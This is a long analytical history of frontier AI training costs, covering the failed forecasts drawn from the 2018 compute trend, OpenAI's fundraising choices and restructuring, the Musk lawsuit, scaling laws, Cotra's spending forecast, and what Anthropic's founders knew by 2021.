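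In a 2022 follow-up to the Sevilla study, Epoch AI repeated that compute could not outpace Moore's law by such a margin for many years. By its own measurements, compute has done so for four years since. A doubling time of 5 to 6 months has lasted much longer than the 3.4-month one did.

### The forecast against what happened

Carey used the figure of a $20 billion training run to argue that the trend would have to end, not to predict one. But a founder who assumed in 2018 that the trend would continue would have expected such a run in 2022, or in about July 2023 by Lohn and Musser's version.

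| Date | What the 2018 trend implied | Nearest actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | a $700 million project (*On AI and Compute*) | GPT-3, 2020: $4.7 million at rental prices |
| March 2023 | at least $47 billion for one experiment (Carey, corrected) | GPT-4: about $90 million of hardware cost, including experiments |
| May 2023 | a $13.25 billion run (Lohn and Musser) | GPT-4: $79 million at rental prices |
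| June 2023 | about 230 million petaflop/s-days (Brockman, starting from AlphaGo Zero) | Grok 4, 2025: about 5.8 million |

The trend was wrong by a factor of more than 100 in every row about cost. In the last row, the largest training run known to Epoch AI in September 2026 was one-fortieth the size that Brockman's claim implies for three years earlier. Carey's corrected figures imply that a single experiment would have cost $50 billion by about April 2023 at the latest, which is as much as OpenAI expects to spend on all its computing in 2026.

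The forecast failed early. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero's final run would have cost $35 million at public prices, while GPT-3's, almost three years later, would have cost under $5 million. The owner's cost for the record run also fell slightly, from about $3 million to about $2 million. Someone who checked the 2018 trend in mid-2020 could reasonably have concluded that Pesenti had been right and that costs had stopped growing.

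People who thought in 2019 that companies were near their limit were wrong by a wide margin. Facebook's parent company, Meta, later trained Llama 3.1 405B at a rental cost of about $170 million. Grok 4 came close to Carey's 18-year milestone three and a half years after his trend would have reached it. It cost about $490 million, a tenth or less of the price his figures imply, because the price of computing had fallen at roughly the faster of his two rates.

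A founder could have learned from the trend without fully believing it, because the conclusion that matters for funding holds even if the estimated speed of growth is far off. If a founder in July 2018 had assumed that each tenfold rise in cost would take twice as long as the corrected trend suggested, they would still have forecast that the cost of the largest experiment would rise from $10 million to reach $1 billion between late 2022 and late 2023. The first known billion-dollar experiment came in 2025, if the median ratio that Cottier and colleagues found between a model's total compute and the compute for its final run also holds for Grok 4. The half-speed forecast would then have been two or three years early, which is close enough to be useful for planning.

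The evidence available in 2018 supported a much better projection than the evidence of 2015, when reasonable projections for 2023 ran from a few thousand dollars to $58 million. The main improvement was in the starting point, because by 2018 somebody had spent millions of dollars on one experiment. Two more tenfold rises would bring the cost to about $1 billion, as much as OpenAI's donors had pledged and roughly seven times what they gave in cash. The growth could have stopped before then, as it briefly seemed to, but a lab that meant to stay at the frontier had no good reason to rely on that.

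The public evidence in 2018 left the timing very uncertain, and a billion-dollar experiment could have been two years away or ten. The people best placed to know this included Amodei, who had co-written the analysis, and Jack Clark, who was thanked in it for his help. Both later co-founded Anthropic.

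## 2018–2019: whether compute costs forced OpenAI to take investors

When OpenAI published its compute trend in May 2018, its leaders had already spent ten months trying to raise large sums of money. In March 2019 they announced a company that could take money from investors, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. Altman later told Musk that they "saw no alternative" to changing OpenAI's structure, given how much capital they needed. His claim depends on whether anyone would have supplied billions without wanting a return, and on why OpenAI needed that much, since a lab with a smaller goal would have needed less.

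### A company under Musk, or more donations

In August and September 2017, OpenAI's leaders negotiated with Musk over creating a for-profit company, which Brockman and Sutskever hoped would initially raise $200 million to $1 billion. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes messages and emails from those weeks. Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the shares. On 13 September he wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control", though he expected his influence to fall to about a quarter as the board grew to 16 people.

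A week later Brockman and Sutskever objected that these terms could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. Musk replied within ten minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. By 22 September Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had agreed to keep the nonprofit.

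The plan for a company had failed because of a dispute over control, and OpenAI still needed the money. That day Zilis, the go-between, told Musk how much the others thought donors might give. Brockman and Sutskever believed that a serious effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars. Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. He also said that "Holden", presumably Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had disliked the for-profit plan and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman suggested $100 million, but Karnofsky hadn't firmly committed to anything.

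Altman's guess turned out to be closer. OpenAI's tax returns list about $86 million in contributions from 2018 to 2021. But this isn't a fair test of what donors would have given without investors, because OpenAI had investors for most of that time, and people have less reason to donate to a lab that investors are funding. For example, under Karnofsky's reported condition, OpenAI risked losing a donation worth nearly twice its 2018 spending if it took investors.

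### A token sale, Tesla and capped returns

OpenAI next considered an initial coin offering (ICO), which would raise money by selling newly created digital tokens to the public. Zilis later described the plan as an "instrument to purchase compute in advance", so buyers may have been paying for a claim on future computing. In January 2018 Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns about it. Musk refused to support it because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility, and Brockman replied that OpenAI's leaders had been coming to the same view.

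Musk's refusal was part of an exchange on 31 January about whether OpenAI could compete at all. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, had sent Musk a chart of the papers each institution submitted to a leading conference, which showed Google far ahead. Musk forwarded it to OpenAI's leaders and told them they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" without immediate and dramatic action.

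Brockman agreed that OpenAI had to change course. He wanted it to have custom chips, a massive data centre and 900 staff within three years, compared with about 40 staff at the start of 2017. He reported that the people they had talked to had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. But he wrote that OpenAI must "try our best to remain a non-profit", because its moral high ground was its biggest tool. He didn't explain how donations could pay for the chips, data centre and staff.

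Karpathy, writing only to Musk, thought OpenAI was burning cash and couldn't reach the scale to compete seriously. He estimated that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting compute, and might by then be spending half a billion dollars a year. Google's parent company earned about $20 billion a year and could easily afford that. Karpathy wrote that a for-profit OpenAI would probably attract a lot of investment, but that building a product would take attention away from research, and investors "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions".

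The only route he found promising was for Tesla to absorb OpenAI, develop self-driving cars with its help, and use the revenue to fund AI research. This advice suited his employer, and it depended on Tesla having a working self-driving system within two or three years. His warning about investors is harder to dismiss. Musk forwarded the message to Brockman and Sutskever the next morning, so two of OpenAI's founders had a written prediction that raising capital would change OpenAI's direction more than a year before they announced their deal with investors.

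According to OpenAI, Tesla would have provided a budget of $1 billion right away, growing exponentially after that, but the team didn't want to work there. Brockman and Sutskever had already objected to Tesla in September, when they thought Musk might use it to buy the chip company Cerebras. They pointed out that Tesla's duty to maximise its shareholders' returns didn't match OpenAI's mission.

Musk left the board in February. By March, Altman was designing an investment for four or five large companies, which could earn up to 50 times what they put in. Zilis reported that the companies seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons", so they apparently wanted access to OpenAI's work more than the return.

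| Route | Money under discussion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Company under Musk's control, 2017 | $200 million to $1 billion at the start | Brockman and Sutskever objected to his terms |
| Donations, 2017 | tens of millions (Altman) to hundreds of millions (Brockman and Sutskever) | about $86 million from 2018 to 2021 |
| Token sale, January 2018 | no published figure | OpenAI dropped it by March |
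| Absorption into Tesla, early 2018 | $1 billion a year, then rising | OpenAI's team refused |
| Investors with capped returns, from March 2018 | "many billions" by March 2019 | OpenAI LP |

OpenAI could also have reduced its ambition. In April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that ruled this out. According to the draft, OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to influence how AGI affects society. In the same draft, OpenAI warned that it expected to need "substantial resources".

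On 17 December Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Donations alone wouldn't have lasted that long. Donors gave $137 million in cash altogether, and OpenAI had spent $91 million by the end of 2018, so the remainder wouldn't have covered another year at the 2018 rate. Altman was probably already counting on money from OpenAI's first investors.

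Musk thought the plans were still far too small. On 26 December he gave OpenAI a 0% chance of mattering next to DeepMind and Google "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". He wrote that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately".

He was right that costs would rise but wrong about the urgency, since OpenAI didn't raise billions immediately and still released GPT-3 eighteen months later. His figure exceeded even the optimistic estimate of what donors might give, so anyone at OpenAI who believed him had to look elsewhere for the money.

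### OpenAI LP and the hundredfold cap

OpenAI announced the new company, a limited partnership called OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019. Altman had sent Musk a draft of the announcement five days earlier, and the draft explained the decision to create the company differently from the published version.

In the draft announcement, OpenAI wrote that "we've needed to scale much faster than we'd planned when starting OpenAI" because compute investments were growing exponentially across the field, and that it hadn't been able to raise enough money as a nonprofit. In the published version, OpenAI (2019) wrote instead that it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned" after seeing firsthand that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and it removed the statement about fundraising.

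The draft presents the expansion as forced on OpenAI by competitors' spending, while the final text presents it as OpenAI's own decision. Nobody has explained the edit, and it may have been stylistic. In both versions, OpenAI admits that costs had exceeded its 2015 plan.

Under the new structure, investors and employees were limited partners who could share in the profits, but the nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote when the partners' interests might conflict with the mission. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

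The partnership also limited what investors could earn. For the first round, led by Reid Hoffman and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the limit was 100 times the investment, double the figure that Altman had been considering a year earlier. TechCrunch worked through an example:

- An investor puts in $10 million.
- The investor keeps all returns up to 100 × $10 million = $1 billion.
- If the stake earns $1.5 billion, the other $500 million goes to the nonprofit.

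TechCrunch remarked that some people thought a cap of 100 times an investor's money was a limit in name only. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds. Altman told Musk that all the investors understood they "should never expect a profit", but investors who had ruled out a profit would hardly have needed such a high cap.

In spring 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. At that valuation, a hundredfold cap on returns would have limited the gains of anyone who had invested when the company was worth less than about $8.5 billion, ignoring dilution from later share sales.

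But the cap on returns could do little to prevent mission drift. Until an investment had grown a hundredfold, its investor would gain as much from each extra dollar of profit as they would without a cap. The cap only determined who would receive the profits beyond that point. Until then, OpenAI had to rely on the nonprofit's control and the voting rules to resist pressure from investors.

### Microsoft's billion

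When Altman sent Musk the draft, he was also discussing what he called a multi-billion dollar investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, more than seven times all the cash donors gave OpenAI over its history.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, explained the company's decision to invest in OpenAI at the 2026 trial, WTOP reports. OpenAI had told Microsoft that its systems would become far more powerful with more data and computing. Scott testified that "most of the people at Microsoft were very skeptical" of this claim, but that Microsoft wanted to compete with Google in AI research. OpenAI wanted to pursue what he called very capital-intensive projects, such as giant data centres full of expensive computers.

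Scott was defending an investment that had become enormously valuable, which gave him a reason to stress how risky it had looked. But if he was right about his colleagues, many people at one of the world's largest technology companies still doubted in 2019 that spending billions on compute would pay off. OpenAI's leaders had concluded two years earlier that they would need to spend that much.

Microsoft was also becoming OpenAI's main computing supplier. In December 2018, Altman wrote that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. OpenAI had less bargaining power than in 2016 because its plans now depended on Microsoft's money and data centres.

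In October 2019, Altman told a conference that OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably". Vanian (2019), who reported the remark for Fortune, compared this with the $4.6 billion a year raised by the charity United Way, but called the comparison imperfect because OpenAI now had a for-profit company.

### What the trial revealed about motive

Musk sued in 2024. By the trial in spring 2026, he had narrowed his claims to breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, arguing that Altman and Brockman had taken a charity he had funded and used it to enrich themselves. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had made a binding promise that OpenAI would remain purely a nonprofit, and that developing advanced AI required billions of dollars in computing.

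Musk's best evidence was Brockman's private journal. Fortune (2026) quotes an entry from September 2017, during the negotiations over the company: "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon". In the same entry he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

In November 2017, Brockman and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Local News Matters quotes other entries in which Brockman wrote that he couldn't see them creating a for-profit "without a very nasty fight". He also wrote that Musk would correctly say that "we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit without him.

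Brockman testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyers contrasted this with OpenAI's founding documents, which stated, as The Information reported, that OpenAI was "not organized for the private gain of any person".

These entries show that Brockman wanted to be rich and thought about this while deciding OpenAI's future, but not that he invented the need for compute. Sutskever asked for ten times as many GPUs in June 2017, before any published discussion of shares, and OpenAI's later spending proved that the need was real. In September, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they were willing to give up their equity to work with him, as long as nobody could end up with absolute control of AGI. They had reasons to make themselves look good in that email, but Brockman had less reason to in his private journal, where he named both the loss of choice and the loss of money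 as objections to Musk's terms.

Musk had his own interests. He had wanted most of the shares in 2017 and ran a competing AI company when he sued. Altman told him in 2022 that he had never held equity in OpenAI.

The high cost of compute explains why OpenAI sold part of its future profits to Microsoft, but not why Brockman's own share came to be worth $30 billion. Pay may be part of the explanation, since Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely because competitors paid more, and shares helped it recruit. But OpenAI could have given shares to staff without giving him such a large stake. The evidence suggests that Brockman believed OpenAI needed investors and also saw a chance to get rich.

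The court never decided which motive mattered more. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the evidence unclear when she sent the case to trial in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. On 18 May, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted its finding, so neither she nor the jury ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

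Musk promised to appeal but hadn't filed a notice of appeal by 10 August, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language legal analysis. His lawyers had asked for a separate final judgment on the dismissed claims, which would let him appeal before the rest of the case ended, but the judge hadn't granted it. Competition claims were still pending, and the two sides were in mediation. In July, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported an appeal by Musk's company xAI in a separate trade-secrets case.

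### OpenAI's fundraising since 2019

OpenAI has since raised far more and abandoned the cap. In October 2022 Musk complained to Altman about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation. Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, and Musk blamed that investment for the end of the capped-profit structure, according to Daily Journal. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI announced that its for-profit arm had become a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit had become the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the foundation as still in control, but it now holds ordinary shares and gains in proportion with other shareholders, instead of receiving everything above a cap. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that OpenAI's lawyers valued the foundation's stake at roughly $200 billion at the trial, a little under a quarter of the company's $852 billion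 valuation. By then OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### What the aim forced

The table shows how long donations of various sizes could have funded OpenAI from January 2019. One case assumes that its spending grew from $51.5 million in 2018 at 2.4-fold a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues found for training runs. The other assumes that its spending stayed at $51.5 million a year.

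| Donations | Spending grows 2.4-fold a year | Spending stays at the 2018 level |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million ("tens of millions") | 5 months | 1 year |
| $100 million (Altman's figure for staying a nonprofit) | 10 months | 1.9 years |
| $300 million ("hundreds of millions") | 19 months | 5.8 years |
| $1 billion (the original pledge) | 34 months | 19 years |

Nobody knew this growth rate in 2018, but OpenAI's own compute trend gave its leaders reason to expect faster growth. On the slower trend in the table, annual spending by 2024 would have exceeded even donations of $4.6 billion a year, as much as United Way raised.

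So to compete at the frontier, OpenAI had to take outside capital. Paying the original pledge in full would have delayed this by less than three years. Governments also have that much money, and in July 2017 Brockman had listed a "government project" as OpenAI's eventual final stage, with question marks in place of a date. The published emails contain no request to a government for funding.

OpenAI's leaders could still choose whose money to take. Tesla was offering a billion dollars a year, so Altman's claim that there was no alternative is too strong if he meant that nobody else would pay. Refusing the offer was reasonable for people who feared giving Musk control of AGI, and a partnership under a nonprofit board protected the mission better than becoming a division of a car company would have. The size of the cap, the founders' own stakes and the reliance on one large supplier were also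 choices. High training costs limited OpenAI's bargaining power over some of these terms but did not determine them.

OpenAI's leaders also chose to compete at the frontier. In the draft Charter, OpenAI said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI, and it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that got close first. A smaller lab could have worked towards that goal on donations. At its 2018 size, OpenAI would have needed about $50 million a year. That was within the range that even Altman thought donors might give, though OpenAI would have had to raise that much every year.

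Karpathy argued against staying small. He wrote that a lab that can't compete but publishes its research may be helping Google "for free", since Google can copy any advance and apply it at scale. That is as much a reason to be careful about publishing as a reason to compete, and a small lab could have shared only its safety research. The Charter argued that a lab without leading systems would have too little influence. OpenAI's leaders may have been right, but this was a judgement about influence, which they couldn't have settled by looking at trends in compute. Since 2015 they had aimed to create the first general AI, and they kept that goal after concluding that it would cost billions.

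## Early scaling laws and the first cost forecasts, 2017–2020

OpenAI told its investors that more computing would keep producing better systems. Its 2018 compute trend couldn't establish that, because it covered only how much compute the largest projects had used, not how much developers would gain by using more. Scaling laws provided some of the missing evidence. A lab that has fitted one can estimate what an improvement will cost before paying for it, and can show that estimate to potential funders.

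### Baidu's learning curves

In 2015, Baidu's speech researchers measured how error fell with more data. A larger Baidu team then tested whether other tasks followed the same pattern. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang et al., 2017) covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition.

They cut each training set into random subsets, each about twice as large as the one before, and searched for the model size that worked best on each. Once a subset was large enough for the model to do better than guessing, the error followed a power law, error ∝ m^−β, where m is the amount of data and β sets how steeply the error falls.

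| Task | Measure of error | β | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | images misclassified | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | characters wrong | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | tokens wrong | 0.128 | 220 times |
| Predicting the next character | loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | loss | 0.066 | 36,000 times |

The last column is 2^(1/β). The bottom two rows use cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the text that actually comes next. Halving this loss isn't equivalent to halving an error rate, so the rows are only loosely comparable.

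Language had the most regular curves and also the flattest, so improvement there was predictable but expensive. A reader could have worked out how expensive. For word prediction, the best model size grew as the 0.69 power of the data, and training compute is roughly proportional to model size times data:

- Data for a 10% lower loss: (1/0.9)^(1/0.066) ≈ 4.9 times as much
- Compute: 4.9^1.69 ≈ 15 times as much

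Hestness and colleagues suggested using their curves to project compute needs but didn't estimate the cost. Their experiments took about 50 years of GPU time, which would cost $440,000 to $880,000 at $1 to $2 an hour. In September 2019, another group's *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* extended the approach to model size and data together.

### OpenAI's law for compute

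In January 2020, OpenAI researchers, several of whom later co-founded Anthropic, published a law stated directly in compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of text. The loss fell smoothly as they increased model size, data and compute together, and the relation with compute held across eight orders of magnitude. If a lab divides its compute between model size and data in the best way, the law is L ∝ C^−0.050, where L is the loss and C is the compute. For a 10% lower loss:

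- 0.9 = (C₂ ÷ C₁)^−0.050
- C₂ ÷ C₁ = (1/0.9)^20 ≈ 8.2

At fixed prices, reducing the loss by 10% therefore multiplies the training cost by about eight. The table applies the law to GPT-3, whose training run cost about $4.7 million at rental prices.

| Reduction in loss from GPT-3's level | Compute | Cost at 2020 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 times | $39 million |
| 20% | 87 times | $410 million |
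| 30% | 1,250 times | $5.9 billion |
| 50% | 1 million times | $4.9 trillion |

A lab could wait for cheaper chips instead, but at the 32% annual improvement that Epoch AI measured, an eightfold saving would take more than seven years. A competitor willing to spend more would reach the same scale of training long before then.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that the arrangement of a model's parameters hardly mattered. Changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. This counted against the view Sutskever had put to Musk in 2016, that ideas mattered more than computers. Ideas were still valuable, because loss falls so slowly as compute grows that a new method that lowers it by just 5% saves nearly two-thirds of the compute needed to reach a given loss.

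Kaplan and colleagues also expected the law to break down by around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, though they thought this figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They believed that in compute-efficient training, the amount of data grew slowly as compute increased, so the predicted loss would eventually fall below what that much data could support.

At GPT-3's price per operation, 10,000 petaflop/s-days cost about $13 million. The best evidence available in 2020 therefore supported extrapolating up to runs costing somewhere between $1 million and $130 million. Anyone who expected a billion-dollar run to be worthwhile was assuming that progress would continue past the point where "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" predicted the law would fail.

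### What a lower loss is worth

Customers pay for what a model can do rather than for a lower loss, and the scaling law doesn't predict which abilities will appear at which loss. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss would mean better performance on language tasks. They also thought that smooth improvement in the loss might hide sudden changes in ability.

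A tiny improvement in a model's loss can matter a great deal to users, and nobody could tell from the loss curve which improvements would. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen has edited since, compares a model that always picks the right pronoun for "Janelle" with one that chooses between "he" and "she" at random. Any reader would notice the difference, but it changes the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character.

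Forecasters couldn't derive test scores directly from the scaling laws, so they had to use other data to predict abilities. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, for example, projected test scores from the results of eight models of different sizes. Forecasting revenue from those scores would have required further guesses about what buyers would pay and what competitors would charge. Even a lab that expected a profitable product had to find someone to finance the next run.

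### GPT-3 as a test

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2. Gwern had expected returns to diminish noticeably by this size, but GPT-3's loss stayed close to the predicted curve. The model could also pick up a new task, such as arithmetic or unscrambling words, from a few examples in the user's request, without further training.

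GPT-3's loss was about 25% lower than GPT-2's, at 1.73 nats compared with about 2.3. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different collections of text. Gwern estimated that the loss had roughly halved, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but he gave GPT-2's loss in bits and GPT-3's in nats, a unit 1.44 times as large. By Kaplan's law, halving the loss would have taken a million times GPT-2's compute.

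The correction makes the next step look more expensive for the improvement it would bring. By Kaplan's law, reducing the loss by a further 25% would take roughly 300 times GPT-3's compute, or about $1.4 billion at 2020 prices. That is more than OpenAI's donors had pledged in 2015 and about ten times the cash they gave. A founder could have made this calculation in 2020, although it assumes the law holds well beyond 10,000 petaflop/s-days.

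GPT-3 was strong evidence that the scaling trend continued and that a better model could do surprising new things. It was much weaker evidence about how much money such models could earn, because OpenAI had only begun giving outsiders limited access in the summer of 2020.

### A later correction to the split

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times more compute to make the model about five times larger and use only twice as much data. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens per parameter. They showed this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed DeepMind's Gopher, which was four times as large and used about the same compute. By their rule, the best use of GPT-3's compute would have been to train a model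 of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

The new split made it cheaper to train a model to a given loss. Getting the split right also matters more as budgets grow, because diminishing returns make a poor allocation increasingly expensive (*Scaling Down the Scaling Laws*, 2026).

But the change ruined any budget based on parameter counts. Gwern had guessed that models with trillions of parameters would need budgets of perhaps $10 million to $100 million. For a model with one trillion parameters, at GPT-3's price per operation:

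- With GPT-3's 300 billion tokens: 6 × 10¹² × 3 × 10¹¹ = 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $27 million
- With 20 tokens per parameter: 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about $1.8 billion

So Gwern's guess was reasonable under the 2020 rule but far too low under the 2022 rule. The new rule also largely removed the breakdown expected near 10,000 petaflop/s-days, which resulted from the old rule increasing the data too slowly. xAI used about 580 times that much compute for Grok 4 in 2025. Founders in 2020 could not have known that this obstacle would go away.

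### Who believed that scale would be enough

The strongest version of the scaling hypothesis is that simple neural networks will become generally intelligent if developers make them large enough and train them on enough data. Dario Amodei held something like this view early, though most of the evidence is his own testimony. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, he said he still held his 2017 hypothesis, which he had set out in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". According to a commentary on the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he still thinks the same seven things matter, including compute, data and data quality.

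The date is uncertain. Amodei also said that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the document, and Synced (2020) dates GPT-1 to June 2018. But in the Council on Foreign Relations interview *CEO Speaker Series Dario Amodei Anthropic*, he dated the discovery to 2019 and 2020, when he and his later co-founders were "among the first to recognize" scaling laws. Both accounts could be true if he had a hunch first and took measurements later. Baidu's team had published its power laws for language in 2017, so the basic finding was public before OpenAI's work.

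Whether he wrote the document in 2017 or 2018, Amodei had the two main things needed to forecast costs by the middle of 2018. He believed that compute drove progress, and he had measured how fast its use was growing. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that why more compute led to progress was still unknown. A pattern that nobody can explain might stop without warning.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known public case for computation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which reviewed 70 years of AI research on chess, Go, speech and vision. He argued that researchers in each field had built their own knowledge into programs, and that general methods using more computation had eventually outperformed those programs.

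Sutton attributed the pattern to Moore's law and the falling price of computation, which makes it less of a warning about cost than it may sound. He wrote that massively more computing becomes available to everyone within a little more than the length of a research project. A founder who took only this from him could have planned to stay small and rely on cheaper computers for progress, much as the forecasters of the 1990s and 2000s had expected.

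One of Sutton's critics, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, raised the problem of cost within about a week. In *A Better Lesson*, he objected that humans still had to design the networks and prepare the data, that Moore's law was slowing, and that only very large companies could afford the computing that many networks now needed. He called this "not a sustainable model" for progress. He was right about who could pay, and he wrote about a week after OpenAI had announced a company that could take investors. But he wrongly assumed that the expense would hold the approach back.

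Facebook's Jérôme Pesenti also underestimated how much training costs would rise. *Is AI Development About to Hit Wall* (Knight, 2019) quotes him as saying that a top experiment might already cost seven figures but would not reach nine or ten, because "nobody can afford that". His company reached nine figures in 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B.

These sceptics agreed with the optimists that the largest experiments were getting more expensive, but disagreed about whether the results would be worth the price. GPT-3 changed fewer minds on that question than one might expect. Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that many readers of the GPT-3 paper scoffed at the waste of training such a large model for moderate gains on standard tests. He was a committed believer in scaling and may have exaggerated their scorn, but competitors' behaviour supports his account. By his count, nobody had trained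 a comparable model by 26 October, five months after the paper came out.

He thought Google and DeepMind had the money and staff to do it but lacked the conviction. He believed DeepMind expected to have to invent the parts of an intelligent system one by one. He also doubted that GPT-3 would set off an arms race. If he had been right, a lab that believed in scaling could have stayed ahead for years while spending little more than its competitors. Founders could calculate from the scaling law what each improvement would cost, but the number of improvements they would have to pay for depended on how soon Google committed to scaling.

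### Cotra's spending forecast

Carey had asked in 2018 how long a measured trend could last. In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, released a draft report that forecast how much developers would choose to pay. She wanted to estimate when someone would build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. Then she projected how quickly algorithms would improve, computing would get cheaper and spending would grow.

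For spending, she assumed that the most expensive final training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025 and that this would then double about every two years. The ceiling was 1% of the GDP of the largest country, which she reached by comparison with the biggest national projects of the past:

- A country might spend 1% of its GDP a year for five years, or 5% of one year's GDP in total.
- If the whole project costs five times as much as the final run, the run itself costs 5% ÷ 5 = 1% of GDP.

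Her forecast for 2025 was good. She predicted a cost of $1 billion in 2020 dollars, or roughly $1.2 billion after inflation. Grok 4, the most expensive run with a credible estimate, cost about $490 million, so she was too high by a factor of about 2.5, or less if a developer secretly ran something larger. Reaching $1 billion from GPT-3's $4.7 million in five years required costs to grow 2.9-fold a year, and they grew about 2.5-fold. Projections from the 2018 compute trend had missed by factors of more than 100.

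Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blogger's review of the report, also judges her forecasts of spending and computing prices "pretty close". It finds her forecast of algorithmic progress, which she admitted she had hardly researched, badly wrong. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient a year, but the review puts the true figure at 200%. Over five years, the review's rate would cut the compute needed for a given result about 240-fold, compared with less than fourfold at hers.

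Such gains could have saved a great deal of money for a lab content with the previous year's abilities, but not for one trying to stay ahead. Developers spent more and got much better models, so her spending forecast held despite her mistake about algorithms.

Her forecast for the years after 2025 already looks too low. She expected training costs to double every two years, or grow 41% a year, but they had been growing 2.4-fold a year. A frontier training run would cost $5.7 billion in 2030 at her rate, compared with $39 billion if costs grew from Grok 4's at the historical rate. Nobody knows yet which figure will be closer. She was right that growth must slow as costs approach what a whole economy can pay, but they are still far below that limit.

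### The public record at the end of 2020

Anyone founding a frontier lab in December 2020 could read a forecast of a $1 billion training run within about five years. Cotra's ratio of total cost to the final run implied a project cost of around $5 billion. In 2015, founders would have had to piece together such an estimate from scattered papers. By 2020, they could also read about how the need for money might affect a lab's legal form. Gwern had written that OpenAI changed its corporate structure because it had to earn the money to scale, having neither a large endowment nor a patron like Google.

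A founder could reasonably have doubted the forecast. It was one researcher's assumption in a draft about something else, OpenAI's scaling law was expected to break down not far beyond GPT-3, and respected people in industry thought companies were near their limit. A founder who gave these doubts full weight might have estimated that the largest training runs of the next few years would cost tens of millions of dollars instead of a billion. It would have been much harder to argue that a lab could stay at the frontier for a decade on donations, because that required either scaling to stop working or every rich competitor to ignore it.

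The founders of Anthropic were also unusually close to this evidence. In their January 2020 paper on how model performance improves with compute, Kaplan and colleagues thanked Cotra, Jack Clark and Danny Hernandez for discussions and comments on drafts. Cotra would go on to forecast how much developers would spend on compute.

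## What Anthropic's founders knew and planned in 2021

Anthropic's founders had produced much of the evidence about training costs themselves while at OpenAI. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* names seven co-founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Five of them had helped research the compute trend or the scaling law, or build GPT-3.

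| Co-founder | Compute trend (2018) | Scaling law (January 2020) | GPT-3 paper (May 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | co-author | co-author | co-author |
| Jared Kaplan | – | first-named author | co-author |
| Sam McCandlish | – | co-author | co-author |
| Tom Brown | – | co-author | first-named author |
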